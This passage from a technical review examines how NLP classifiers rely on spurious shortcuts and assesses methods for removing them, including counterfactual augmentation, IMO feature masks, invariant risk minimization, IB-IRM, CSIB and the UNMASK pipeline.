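If Joshi and He are right, making more kinds of edits should help, because fewer genuine features would go untouched. Qiu and colleagues tested this with PairCFR on T5, another pretrained model. They gave each SNLI pair up to four edited versions, which changed either the premise or the hypothesis and aimed for different labels. Average OOD accuracy rose from 58.6% with one version per pair to 64.5% with four. The number of training examples also rose, from 3,300 to 8,300, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Still,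 a model trained on 20,000 unedited pairs reached only 61.2%. Most of that gap came from one stress test on word overlap, where it scored 52.9% and the model trained with four edits scored 67.1%. The edits therefore seem to help mainly with that shortcut rather than with OOD data in general.

### CoBA: broader edits by a language model

Language models make varied edits easier to produce. *SALAD* (2025) uses texts written by a language model for contrastive learning, while *CoBA* (counterbias augmentation; Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds such texts directly to the training data. In CoBA, a language model breaks a text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (*Their burger*, *feels*, *incredibly fresh*). It then rewrites the triples that determine the label, keeps those that contain suspected shortcuts, and composes a new text with the opposite label. The method also reorders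 or drops some of the remaining triples, so the new text can differ from the original much more than a minimal edit would.

CoBA identifies shortcuts by training several classifiers and finding the words that matter most to each. It counts words that matter to a majority as genuine and words that matter only to a minority as spurious. This can catch the quirks of a single model, but a strong shortcut in the data is likely to affect most classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava found, for example, that BERT and RoBERTa both use negation words as a cue in MNLI. A majority vote could count such a word as genuine, and the language model would then rewrite it instead of keeping it. The user can add known shortcuts to the list of spurious words by hand, as Jin and colleagues did for gendered words.

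On human-edited IMDb reviews, CoBA raised BERT's accuracy from 52.3% to 87.2%. AutoCAD, an earlier method that makes minimal edits automatically, reached 86.1%, so CoBA's broader edits added little. The gain over plain BERT is hard to interpret because plain BERT scored 89.3% on edited IMDb reviews in Choi and colleagues' experiments. On edited SNLI pairs, CoBA raised accuracy from 70.2% to 75.8%, and AutoCAD reached 75.6%.

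Jin and colleagues also trained BERT on IMDb and tested it on two other review datasets. They report AUROC, which measures how well scores separate two classes (50 is chance, 100 is perfect). CoBA raised AUROC from 63.2 to 83.2 on SST-2 and from 61.2 to 74.0 on Yelp. AugGPT, which has a language model rewrite texts without regard to shortcuts, reached 83.0 and 71.6. Most of CoBA's out-of-distribution gain may therefore come from more varied training texts rather than from the choice of which words to keep.

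## Masking hidden features from a single training domain: IMO

C2L, PairCFR and CoBA all train on altered copies of texts. In *IMO*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) try to avoid using such copies. They train a classifier on ordinary labeled texts from one domain, such as Yelp reviews, and use it on domains it has never seen. IMO stands for "invariant features masks for out-of-distribution text classification". An invariant feature has the same relationship to the label in every domain. The method looks for such features by switching off as many of the encoder's hidden dimensions as it can while still predicting the training labels.

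### A mask with thresholds

IMO's default encoder comes from BART, a pretrained language model. At a masked layer, each dimension i has a learned weight rᵢ and a learned threshold sᵢ, which are the same for every word of every text. The dimension survives if its weight is at least as large as its threshold:

qᵢ = g(|rᵢ| − sᵢ) and mᵢ = rᵢqᵢ,

where g is a step function that equals 0 below zero and 1 otherwise. The layer multiplies each word's vector by m, which zeroes some dimensions and rescales the rest.

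A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. IMO therefore substitutes an artificial slope when computing gradients. With t = |rᵢ| − sᵢ, the slope is 2 − 4|t| when |t| is at most 0.4, 0.4 for larger |t| up to 1, and zero beyond that. For example, a dimension with a weight of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6 is off, but the slope is 1.6, so training can switch it back on if that would help. If the threshold rises to 1.6, the slope is zero and the classification loss can no longer switch the dimension back on.

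The training loss is the usual log loss plus α Σᵢ exp(−sᵢ). The second term pushes all thresholds up, but more weakly as they rise. *Dynamic Sparse Training* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) developed this kind of threshold and penalty to make networks smaller. One of its image classifiers lost only half a point of accuracy after the method pruned about 98% of the weights. The penalty applies equally to all dimensions, so whether a dimension is kept depends on how much it lowers the loss on the training domain. The penalty depends on the thresholds, not on how many dimensions remain, so if a weight grows along with its threshold, the penalty falls and the dimension stays.

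### Attention and the order of training

IMO also uses the last layer's mask, m, to weight words. Each word's attention score is the dot product of m and the word's masked vector, or Σⱼ mⱼ²hⱼ, where hⱼ is the word's original value in dimension j. The text's representation is the sum of the masked word vectors, each multiplied by its score. In Yelp reviews, words such as *great*, *horrible* and *slow* get high scores. But if the mask keeps a dimension that encodes a shortcut, that dimension can raise the scores of the shortcut's words too. For tasks with more than two labels, each label gets its own last-layer mask, and an additional penalty discourages similar masks.

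IMO trains the top layer's mask first, freezes it, then trains one for the layer below, and continues downward, saving a model at each step. It picks the saved model that does best on held-out texts from the training domain. This is fairer than VIBERT's procedure, which tuned its settings on labeled data from each target. But the shortcuts still work in the held-out texts, so this selection can favor a model that uses them.

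### Results in new domains

Feng and colleagues trained on each of four sentiment datasets (Amazon, Yelp and IMDB reviews, and TweetEval tweets) and tested on the other three, for a total of 12 transfers. IMO averaged 91.81%, compared with 85.80% for plain BART and 88.51% for PDA, a prompt-based method for unseen domains. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a strong model at the time but now long outdated, averaged 88.66% with a few examples in its prompt. IMO scored highest on ten transfers and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the other two, both tested on IMDB.

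IMO beat plain BART on every transfer, but the gains were uneven. On the transfer from IMDB to TweetEval, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 89.6%. Without that transfer, the average gain falls from 6.0 to 4.6 points.

For topic classification, Feng and colleagues trained on the titles of news articles and tested on their descriptions, and vice versa. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four topics, rose from 80.1 to 89.4 for titles to descriptions and from 71.2 to 82.0 in the other direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 85.1 and 79.3, respectively. They also trained on Chinese conversations written by ChatGPT and tested on conversations written by people, to predict things like the speakers' relationship, and the average rose from 29.0 to 37.3.

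IMO helped much more when the training set was small. With 1,000 Amazon reviews, it averaged 88.2% on the other three sentiment datasets, while BART without the masks or attention averaged 68.4%. The gap shrank to 4.8 points with a million reviews and 4.7 with 3.6 million. More reviews from the same source don't weaken a shortcut, so the part of the gain that disappears with more data probably comes from less overfitting. The remaining gain of about five points could come from less reliance on shortcuts or from a better way of combining the word vectors.

 

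The baseline in the 1,000-review comparison also looks weak, since Choi and colleagues' plain BERT, trained on about 1,700 reviews, did far better on edited reviews. Feng and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 training texts for consistently good performance.

### Which part of the method helps

The ablations on the 12 sentiment transfers separate the masks, the attention and the order of training.

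| Version of BART | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No masks, no attention | 85.91 |
| Masks without attention | 88.52 |
| Attention without masks | 88.95 |
| Attention, mask on the last layer only | 90.49 |
| Full IMO, trained from top to bottom | 91.81 |
| Masks trained from bottom to top | 73.33 |
| All masks trained at once | 71.93 |

Attention alone gives about half of the 5.9-point gain. Adding a mask on the last layer brings the gain to 4.6 points, and the masks on all the lower layers add only 1.3 more.

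The versions in the last two rows use the same kind of masks and sparsity penalty as the full method, yet they score more than 12 points below BART with no masks. If sparsity reliably selected the invariant features, the order of training shouldn't matter this much. Feng and colleagues suggest that a mask on a low layer can remove something that important features in higher layers depend on, and Liu, Xu and colleagues give a similar warning about pruning networks layer by layer. Training from the top layer down avoids much of this damage. It also saves the model with only a last-layer mask first, so that version can still be selected at the end if the lower masks do harm.

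The method used to learn the mask also matters. Feng and colleagues tried three other implementations, including one with a single threshold for a whole layer. These averaged 88.97%, 86.06% and 83.85%, so none clearly beat attention without masks. The gain therefore seems to depend on careful optimization at least as much as on sparsity.

IMO also improved other encoders, raising T5 from 83.67% to 90.01% and BERT from 83.58% to 88.64%. But plain BERT scored 86.69% in the main comparison, and using that baseline reduces the gain from IMO to about two points.

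### Are the discarded features spurious?

To find out what the masks had removed, Feng and colleagues inverted them, so that only the discarded dimensions passed through. They then trained a new final layer and kept everything else frozen. This classifier scored 89.01% on Yelp, the training domain, compared with 95.94% for IMO. It also lost more accuracy in new domains. On TweetEval, for example, it lost 11.2 points, while IMO lost 4.3. Feng and colleagues conclude that the masks reduce the use of spurious features.

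However, a classifier that uses only genuine but weaker features could also lose more points, because it makes more mistakes to begin with. The next table gives the error rates in percent and, in brackets, each rate as a multiple of the error in the training domain.

| Training → test | Kept features | Discarded features |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp → Yelp | 4.1 | 11.0 |
| Yelp → Amazon | 5.1 (1.3) | 14.9 (1.4) |
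| Yelp → IMDB | 9.9 (2.4) | 18.8 (1.7) |
| Yelp → TweetEval | 8.4 (2.1) | 22.2 (2.0) |
| Amazon → Amazon | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| Amazon → Yelp | 4.9 (1.0) | 13.4 (1.4) |
| Amazon → IMDB | 9.1 (2.0) | 17.5 (1.8) |
| Amazon → TweetEval | 8.9 (1.9) | 22.5 (2.3) |

On average, the error grows by a factor of about 1.8 for the kept features and 1.7 for the discarded ones. Ratios may not be the right scale, but the apparent difference in robustness shows up only when the change is measured in percentage points. The discarded features also still give 77% to 87% accuracy in new domains, so most of what they encode must be real information about sentiment. A test with a planted shortcut, like the punctuation in the INVRAT experiment, would show much more directly whether the masks remove shortcuts.

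Feng and colleagues also compared the masks that IMO learned on different domains. They divided the number of dimensions that both masks keep by the number that at least one keeps, and this overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.65. The range is hard to interpret without knowing how many dimensions each mask keeps, because two random masks that each kept two thirds of the dimensions would overlap by 0.5. A dimension that is useful in several review datasets may also still encode a shortcut that those datasets share.

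### The argument from sparsity to causes

IMO's theoretical case is that a sparse classifier should end up with the features that cause the label. It replaces the penalty with a simpler one, which charges α for every feature linked to the label. Suppose there is one causal feature C and one non-causal feature S. If

p(Y|C,S) = p(Y|C),

S adds nothing once C is known, so dropping S leaves the log loss unchanged and avoids the penalty α, while dropping C raises the log loss. If α is small enough, the best classifier keeps C and drops S.

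The equation follows from three assumptions that Feng and colleagues take from *DRCFS* (Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues, 2023): the label is a function of its causes plus noise, the noise is independent of all the features, and the label has no effect on any feature. Under these assumptions, a shortcut can be correlated with the label only through the genuine cause. Such a shortcut is redundant once the cause is known, so it would not improve ERM's predictions either, given unlimited data and a perfect representation of the cause. Sparsity would therefore help mainly when data are scarce, which fits the pattern in the Amazon experiment.

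### A confounded shortcut

The second assumption rules out some of the most common shortcuts. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give the example of predicting whether readers will vote a product review helpful. Books may get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers may vote reviews helpful more often. A positive tone then predicts helpful votes without causing them, because both depend on the type of product.

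Some made-up numbers show what this does to the argument. Suppose half of the reviews are of books and half of clothing, and half of each are detailed. The chance of a helpful vote is as follows:

| | Detailed | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 95% | 65% |
| Clothing | 35% | 5% |

Detail is the genuine cue, and predicting from it alone gives 65% accuracy. Tone has no effect on votes, but 90% of book reviews are upbeat and only 10% of clothing reviews are, so predicting from tone alone gives 74%. Among detailed reviews, 89% of the upbeat ones get a helpful vote, compared with 41% of the others. Tone therefore adds information even when the classifier already uses the genuine cue, so the equation does not hold.

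Detail carries 0.07 bits of information about the label, tone carries 0.17, and the two together carry 0.26. If α is below about 0.09 bits, the best classifier keeps both cues but follows tone whenever they disagree. Between 0.09 and 0.17 it keeps only tone, and above 0.17 it keeps neither. No value of α makes it keep detail alone, for much the same reason that a bottleneck favors a strong shortcut. On a site where tone is unrelated to the type of product, following tone would give 50% accuracy, while following detail would still give 65%.

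If BART's vectors encoded product type clearly enough, a mask could keep product type and drop tone, since tone adds nothing once detail and product type are known. But many confounders never appear in the text. Quinzan and colleagues illustrate how serious this problem is with two datasets that have the same distribution, one where a feature determines the label and one where the feature and the label only share noise. No method can distinguish these cases from such data alone, however it penalizes features.

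The measured effect of a cue can also depend on which other cues are in the model. *Effects of Multi-Aspect Online Reviews with Unobserved Confounders* (2021) reports that in an ordinary model of ratings, praise for a business's service had a negative weight when the model included six aspects of sentiment, but a positive weight when the researchers added a seventh.

### When the rating comes before the text

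Feng and colleagues justify the third assumption by saying that people assign labels after they have seen the text. That is true of annotators, but a Yelp reviewer may choose a star rating first and then write the review to explain it.

In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how often this happens. They scored the sentiment of every sentence in a review. If the star rating was closest to the average of all the sentences, they inferred that the text led to the rating. If it was closest to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one, they inferred that the rating came first, because psychologists have found that quick overall judgments depend heavily on peaks and endings. By this measure, the rating came first in 44% of Yelp reviews and 46% of Amazon reviews. The evidence is indirect, since nobody asked the reviewers which came first,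 but it makes the third assumption doubtful for two of IMO's four sentiment datasets.

If the rating comes before the review text, even *great* is an effect of the label rather than a cause. A classifier should still use it, and one trained to minimize log loss will. Yu, Liu and Li (2018), in *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection*, explain that the best features for prediction include a label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. For lung cancer, their example, these include coughing, which the cancer causes, and allergies, which also cause coughing. So a sparse classifier that predicts well in one domain hasn't necessarily found causes.

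### Masks and counterexamples

IMO builds on a result from computer vision. *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) found that even a network that relies on spurious features contains a smaller network that does better OOD. That smaller network is hard to find with biased training data. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested the search on handwritten digits whose color matched the label in all but 0.5% of the training images. On test images without that bias, a mask trained with the ordinary loss scored 61.0%, below ERM's 62.4%.

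Park and colleagues' own method first trains a deliberately biased network and uses its mistakes to identify images that break the pattern. It then gives those images more weight while learning the mask, and reaches 93.4%. In an ablation with 1% of such images and a weaker optimizer, extra weight alone raised accuracy from 43.1% to 73.2%, and adding the mask raised it to 84.8%. Sparsity can therefore help a good deal once the training data contain enough evidence against the shortcut.

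*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) describes the same problem in image models. Even when a model receives features that are already stable across domains, ordinary training pushes it to ignore them in favor of unstable ones that predict better in the training domain. The paper proposes hiding random features during training so that the model can't always depend on the unstable ones. Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian, in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution (Student Abstract)*, instead train on several domains and keep only the parts of the network that are useful across them.

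## Using several training environments: invariant risk minimization

IMO looks for invariant features in data from a single domain, where a shortcut can seem as stable as a genuine cue. Data from several environments can help distinguish the two, because the shortcut's correlation with the label varies between environments. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of cow photos, 80% of which show green pasture in one country and 90% in another. Unlike the shape of a cow, the link between cows and grass varies between the two countries. Developers usually shuffle their data together before training, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this destroys the information about what varies.

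Suppose the toy example from the first section has a second training batch of the same size, in which the shortcut agrees with the label 80% of the time instead of 95%, while the genuine cue stays at 85%. ERM pools the batches, so the shortcut is right 87.5% of the time overall, and the classifier still follows it and scores 10% at test. (If the shortcut agreed only 70% of the time in the second batch, its pooled agreement would be 82.5%, and the classifier would use the genuine cue instead.) Classifiers trained separately on the two batches would both give the genuine cue a weight of 1.73, but the shortcut's weight would be 2.94 in the first batch and 1.39 in the second.

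### The objective and the gradient penalty

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation Φ for which the same final classifier w is the best one in every environment:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimize Rₑ(w∘Φ) in each environment e separately.

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Without the condition on w, the objective is ERM with equal weight on each environment. In the toy example, a representation that contains only the genuine cue meets the condition. One that contains both cues fails because the best weights differ between the batches, and one that contains only the shortcut fails because the best confidence in it is 95% in one batch and 80% in the other.

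Checking the condition directly would mean finding the best classifier in every environment for each candidate representation. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead. The network Φ now produces the label scores itself, and w is just a number that multiplies them and always equals 1. The loss is

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The gradient measures how the loss in an environment would change if all the scores became slightly larger. If larger scores would lower the loss, the classifier is underconfident there, and if they would raise it, the classifier is overconfident. The penalty is zero only if making the scores slightly larger or smaller would not lower the loss in any environment.

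Suppose a classifier uses only the shortcut, with a weight of 1.95, which best fits the pooled data. It is always 87.5% confident but is right 95% of the time in the first batch and 80% in the second. The gradients are about −0.15 and +0.15, so both batches add to the penalty. A classifier that uses only the genuine cue is 85% confident and right 85% of the time in both batches, so its penalty is zero.

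In the toy example, the penalty is also zero for a classifier that gives both cues zero weight and so ignores the text. Only the ordinary loss discourages this solution, so a large λ risks producing it.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes two other problems. First, a truly invariant relationship may not look invariant in a finite sample. The genuine cue might by chance be right 84% of the time in one batch and 86% in the other, and a strict test would then reject it. Second, IRM chooses among invariant predictors by their training loss, so it can select one that does worse OOD.

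### Three routes to a shortcut

The 2026 study by Grunenwald and colleagues tests whether IRM's success depends on how the shortcut arose. It distinguishes three routes:

- **Label-generated:** The label gives rise to the cue. For example, a crowd worker who has to write a contradiction adds *not*.
- **Confounded:** Something else influences both the cue and the label, as the type of product did with tone and helpful votes in the earlier review example.
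- **Selected:** The way texts enter the dataset links the cue to the label. If a collection keeps mostly long descriptions of romances and short descriptions of thrillers, length predicts genre.

Grunenwald and colleagues created a shortcut of each kind in three datasets. The tasks were to predict whether an Amazon book review is helpful, which of four topics an AG News article covers, and whether a film description is of a thriller or a romance.

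To create a spurious feature that depended on the label, they inserted a word such as *pine* or *ash* before common function words throughout the text. The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They also flipped 20% of the training labels at random so that the inserted word would remain useful alongside the text's real content. To create a spurious feature through confounding, they used a hidden variable that changed some of the labels and also determined the inserted word, with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other.

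The selection experiments created shortcuts only by choosing which texts to keep, without inserting anything. In the two training environments, 70% and 90% of the texts fit a pattern, such as helpful reviews having high star ratings, or romances being long and thrillers short. All the shortcuts were reversed at test time.

Both methods trained only the final layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT encoder. The table lists accuracy in percent, first for ERM and then for IRM.

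| Route and dataset | In distribution | OOD | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated, Amazon | 81.4 → 75.8 | 11.7 → 67.2 | +55.5 |
| Label-generated, AG News | 81.0 → 76.9 | 41.7 → 79.8 | +38.1 |
| Label-generated, films | 81.2 → 79.0 | 14.7 → 72.8 | +58.1 |
| Confounded, Amazon | 86.9 → 83.3 | 50.1 → 63.8 | +13.7 |
| Confounded, AG News | 86.2 → 74.5 | 24.4 → 69.9 | +45.5 |
| Confounded, films | 74.0 → 71.8 | 62.2 → 69.1 | +6.9 |
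| Selected, Amazon | 84.3 → 78.8 | 54.4 → 72.1 | +17.7 |
| Selected, AG News | 92.6 → 88.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | +8.0 |
| Selected, films | 79.4 → 71.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 | +49.2 |

IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 points out of distribution and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points in distribution. These are strong results against shortcuts that predict the label well, where an information bottleneck does worst. The researchers also varied how much the shortcut's strength differed between the two environments. A small difference was often enough for IRM to help, and larger differences tended to help more. With no difference, IRM did no better than ERM.

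IRM also kept its OOD accuracy when the genuine signal got weaker. When the Amazon reviews contained a shortcut generated from the labels, raising the share of flipped training labels from zero to 25% lowered ERM's OOD accuracy from 41.2% to 6.1%, but lowered IRM's only from 67.6% to 67.2%.

The way λ was chosen makes the results less impressive. Grunenwald and colleagues set it to 100 because that value most often gave the best or nearly the best OOD accuracy, so they tuned IRM on the kind of test data that was supposed to be unseen. However, they used the same value for all nine comparisons, and IRM with λ values from 50 to 125 also beat ERM in most of the label-generated and selected cases.

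For confounding, however, ERM beat every IRM setting in this search for all twelve combinations of dataset and label noise, and it beat λ = 100 by two to five points. ERM's accuracy on the Amazon reviews was 74% to 78% here, compared with 50% in the main experiment, so the shortcut apparently did much less harm. The penalty can evidently reduce accuracy when a shortcut isn't very misleading.

IRM also fails if the hidden variable's influence on the label changes between environments, because the genuine relationship is then no longer stable. The film task has a separate weakness, because the genre gives rise to the description. If thrillers made up half of one environment and 80% of the other, the same description should get a different probability of being a thriller in each, even from a classifier that uses only genuine cues. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the genres balanced, so their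 results don't cover this case.

### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested IRM on the naturally occurring correlation between gender and occupation in Bias in Bios. They chose ten pairs of occupations, each with one mostly male and one mostly female. They resampled the biographies so that the person's gender was the typical one for the occupation 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never at test time. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because occupation-specific vocabulary otherwise predicts the occupation very well.

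IRM raised average OOD accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78% and improved it for every pair of occupations. The average rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five pairs with the most similar biographies, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for five pairs with very different biographies. ERM seems to rely more on gender when the occupations are hard to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is slightly worse than guessing.

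This experiment used a natural cue, but with an artificially strong correlation and noisy labels. In a single run with six occupations and the gender correlation reversed at test time, ERM still scored 70.6%, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed gender. A natural shortcut may therefore do much less harm when the text contains other good cues.

The next experiment used actors' names in film reviews, a test borrowed from work on how shortcuts operate inside a classifier. The researchers replaced an actor's name in 5% of the training reviews. In one environment, the new name was always Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. In the other, this pairing held 85% of the time. They then tested each review in its original form, with the name that matched its label, and with the misleading name.

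| Accuracy (%) | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Matching name | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Misleading name | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| Pooled OOD accuracy | 73.9 | 70.4 |

The strong penalty reduced the average harm caused by a misleading name from 18.6 to 4.9 points, but it also lowered pooled accuracy. Pooled accuracy favors ERM here because it includes the reviews where the name helps.

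The 4.9-point figure also averages two opposite effects. Adding Morgan Freeman's name to a negative review still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while adding Adam Sandler's to a positive one raised it by 5.1. The penalty had reversed the classifier's response to Sandler's name instead of removing it. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the two names may have had unequal associations in the pretrained encoder, so a single penalty affected them differently.

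A weaker penalty, with λ = 10, raised pooled accuracy slightly to 74.5%, but a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points. IRM offered a better compromise when the names appeared in 25% of the training reviews. With λ = 50, pooled accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 71.7% for ERM, and the drop caused by a misleading name shrank from 29.1 points to 11.5.

### Why earlier results were mixed

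IRM had performed much worse in earlier tests on text. Koh and colleagues evaluated it on the WILDS benchmark and, according to Grunenwald and colleagues, found no consistent advantage over ERM. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) also describes the evidence that IRM outperforms ERM as limited.

The environments in WILDS come from how the data were collected. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) describes the WILDS Amazon task, in which each of the 7,676 customers who wrote the reviews is a separate domain. If a harmful shortcut is about equally strong for most customers, IRM can't detect it. The genuine relationship may also vary, since one customer's "good" may mean four stars and another's five. IRM would then penalize a feature that the classifier needs.

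The other mixed result, for NLI, comes from *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021), which moved step by step from an artificial task to natural shortcuts. Dranker and colleagues built their environments around known shortcuts, although Grunenwald and colleagues say the study used MNLI's natural genres.

For the natural shortcuts, Dranker and colleagues trained a model that could use only the suspected cue, such as a BERT that read just the hypothesis. They then sorted the examples where this model was confident by whether it was right. From these they assembled two environments in which the cue indicated the correct label 70% and 90% of the time, not counting examples where the model was unsure. The table compares ERM and IRM when the shortcut usually or always helps and when it always misleads. Scores are accuracies in percent, except in the last row, which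 gives macro F1.

| | Shortcut helps | Shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial task with letters | 85.3 → 75.4 | 0.0 → 100.0 |
| Tokens added to SNLI | 93.5 → 92.3 | 79.2 → 83.5 |
| Hypothesis cues in SNLI | 97.4 → 91.4 | 62.6 → 65.1 |
| Word overlap in MNLI | 96.7 → 95.4 | 62.7 → 64.1 |

IRM worked perfectly on the artificial task, but its gains on natural cues were only 2.5 and 1.4 points and varied widely between runs. It didn't help on outside tests. On the three kinds of non-entailed pairs in HANS, ERM scored 0.4%, 1.2% and 5.8%, while IRM scored lower, at 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.8%. On SNLI pairs with edited premises, the two methods were about equal.

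These gains are much smaller than Grunenwald and colleagues', and the difference between the environments can't explain why, since both studies used strengths of 70% and 90%. One likely reason is that the shortcut was less useful for ERM. In the test with added tokens, a BERT trained without them scored about 89%, while the tokens matched the label only 80% of the time in training. BERT trained with ERM therefore still scored 79.2% when every token was misleading, which left little room for improvement. Grunenwald and colleagues, by contrast, had added label noise so that their inserted words could compete with the rest of the text as predictors of the label.

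For natural cues, the environments must also have been less precise, since the overlap model was right only 48% of the time. The examples on which a hypothesis cue misleads are also harder in themselves, so no method can be expected to close the whole gap between them and the examples where the cue helps. Only three of five annotators had agreed on the label for 31% of the first group, compared with 11% of the second.

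Dranker and colleagues also found that IRM lost its advantage when the shortcut was weaker or rarer, or when there was less training data. In some runs on smaller datasets with natural cues, accuracy fell to near chance even on the training data. The model appears to have avoided the IRM penalty by ignoring the text. Because they chose their settings without OOD data, their small gains are a fairer estimate of what a developer without such data could expect.

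Dranker and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT, which may also explain the difference. A network that fits nearly every training example has almost no loss in any environment, so its gradients and penalty are close to zero whatever features it uses. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the encoder avoids this problem and that their results may not carry over to fine-tuned models.

The 2026 study also notes that its inserted words are simpler than natural differences in style or vocabulary, and that it did not compare IRM with rival methods. One rival, Group DRO, minimizes the loss on the group where that loss is highest, but needs group labels. Another, JTT, gives more weight to examples that an initial ERM model got wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that IRM can remove a strong shortcut when the environments expose it, but not that IRM is the best way to do so.

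### Adding a bottleneck to IRM

IRM can also fail to remove a shortcut when the genuine features already determine the label. Ahuja and colleagues give an example with two features. The genuine one always matches the label, and the shortcut matches it with a different probability in each environment. A classifier that gives the genuine feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0.9 makes no errors in any environment, because the genuine feature always outweighs the shortcut. Judged by its errors, this classifier is optimal in every environment, so it satisfies the invariance condition while still using the shortcut, and adding more environments would not change this.

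The shortcut does harm when its value is more extreme than in training. If both features are +1 or −1 in training but the shortcut reaches −2 at test time, a text whose genuine feature is +1 gets a score of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and the wrong label. This could happen if a shortcut word appeared far more often in a text than in any training example.

An information bottleneck solves this case because the shortcut takes extra bits to encode but adds no information about the label beyond what the genuine feature provides. If the labels are noisy and the shortcut predicts them better than the genuine feature does, a bottleneck can keep the shortcut, and the invariance condition is needed to reject it.

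Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two in IB-IRM, which minimizes

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² + γ Var(Φ) ], again with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The last term penalizes the variance of the network's output as a proxy for the information in that output, which is hard to compute. Variance can serve as a proxy because reducing it lowers the maximum entropy the output can have.

The experiments used images, including handwritten digits with color as the shortcut. When the digit determined the label, IRM scored 61.5%, while IB-IRM and ERM with the bottleneck both scored 71.8%. When the labels were noisy and color added information about them, ERM with the bottleneck scored 50.2%, IRM 67.0% and IB-IRM 67.7%. IB-IRM was the only method that did well in both cases. On two sets of natural photos, however, ERM with the bottleneck did better than IB-IRM.

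### Asking for labels on counterfactual examples

*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) shows that IB-IRM still fails if a shortcut separates the labels perfectly in every training environment and is simpler than the genuine feature. In one example, the genuine feature takes six equally likely values, three for each label, and requires about 2.58 bits, while the shortcut takes only two values in each environment and requires one bit. Both predict every training label, so both pass the invariance condition, and the bottleneck selects the shortcut because it requires fewer bits. If the shortcut's relationship to the label reverses at test time, the classifier gets every noise-free label wrong.

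No method could tell the two features apart from these data alone, so Deng and Jia's method, CSIB, asks for more information:

1. Train a classifier with a bottleneck, without the invariance condition.
2. Separate the part of the input that the classifier uses from the part it ignores.
3. Make two copies of a training example. Set the used part to opposite extremes in the two copies and leave the rest unchanged.
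4. Ask a person to label both copies. If they get the same label, the used part is spurious, so remove it from the data and start again. If the labels differ, keep the classifier.

CSIB can work with a single environment because a person's answers provide the information that other environments would have provided. In a test on colored digits, the color agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at test. ERM scored 9.9%, IRM 20.4%, IB-IRM 43.8% and CSIB 60.0%.

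Deng and Jia's guarantee covers linear classification, and their experiments used synthetic data and colored digits rather than text. CSIB's third step would be difficult to apply to a text encoder, because a representation with one part set to an extreme value may not correspond to any text that a person could read and label. Editors can write counterfactual texts directly, as they did for Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, but someone has to decide which property to change.

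## Discovering shortcuts and comparing ways to remove them: UNMASK

CSIB relies on a person to say whether a property the classifier uses is spurious. In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava use language models for most of this work. One model proposes shortcuts, statistical tests rule out most of them, and tests on edited texts show which of the rest a classifier uses. The researchers then group examples by the confirmed shortcuts so that they can compare several removal methods on the same classifiers.

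### From a guess to an executable rule

Negation in MNLI hypotheses shows how the pipeline works. The language model GPT-4o first reads 5,000 MNLI pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. For negation, the code checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, such as *no*, *never* and *didn't*.

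Code gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to run on a whole dataset. When the researchers had language models check for patterns instead, the best one, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the code 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% on patterns that combined or negated conditions. But a rule covers only the cases it spells out. The negation list leaves out *nobody* and *cannot*, and because the code splits the text only at spaces, it doesn't recognize the word *nothing* when a period follows.

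Qwen3-32B checks each rule against the examples that inspired it, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. Removing duplicates and broken rules cut the 625 MNLI candidates to 172. The pipeline then runs the remaining rules on all 5,000 pairs to find which are associated with a label. A rule needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and must pass a significance test that corrects for the number of rules. The association must also hold in the 30% of pairs held out from the first test. Of the rules that pass, UNMASK keeps the ten with the highest scores, giving equal weight to the log odds ratio, the share of pairs matching the rule that have the label, and the share of the label's pairs that match the rule.

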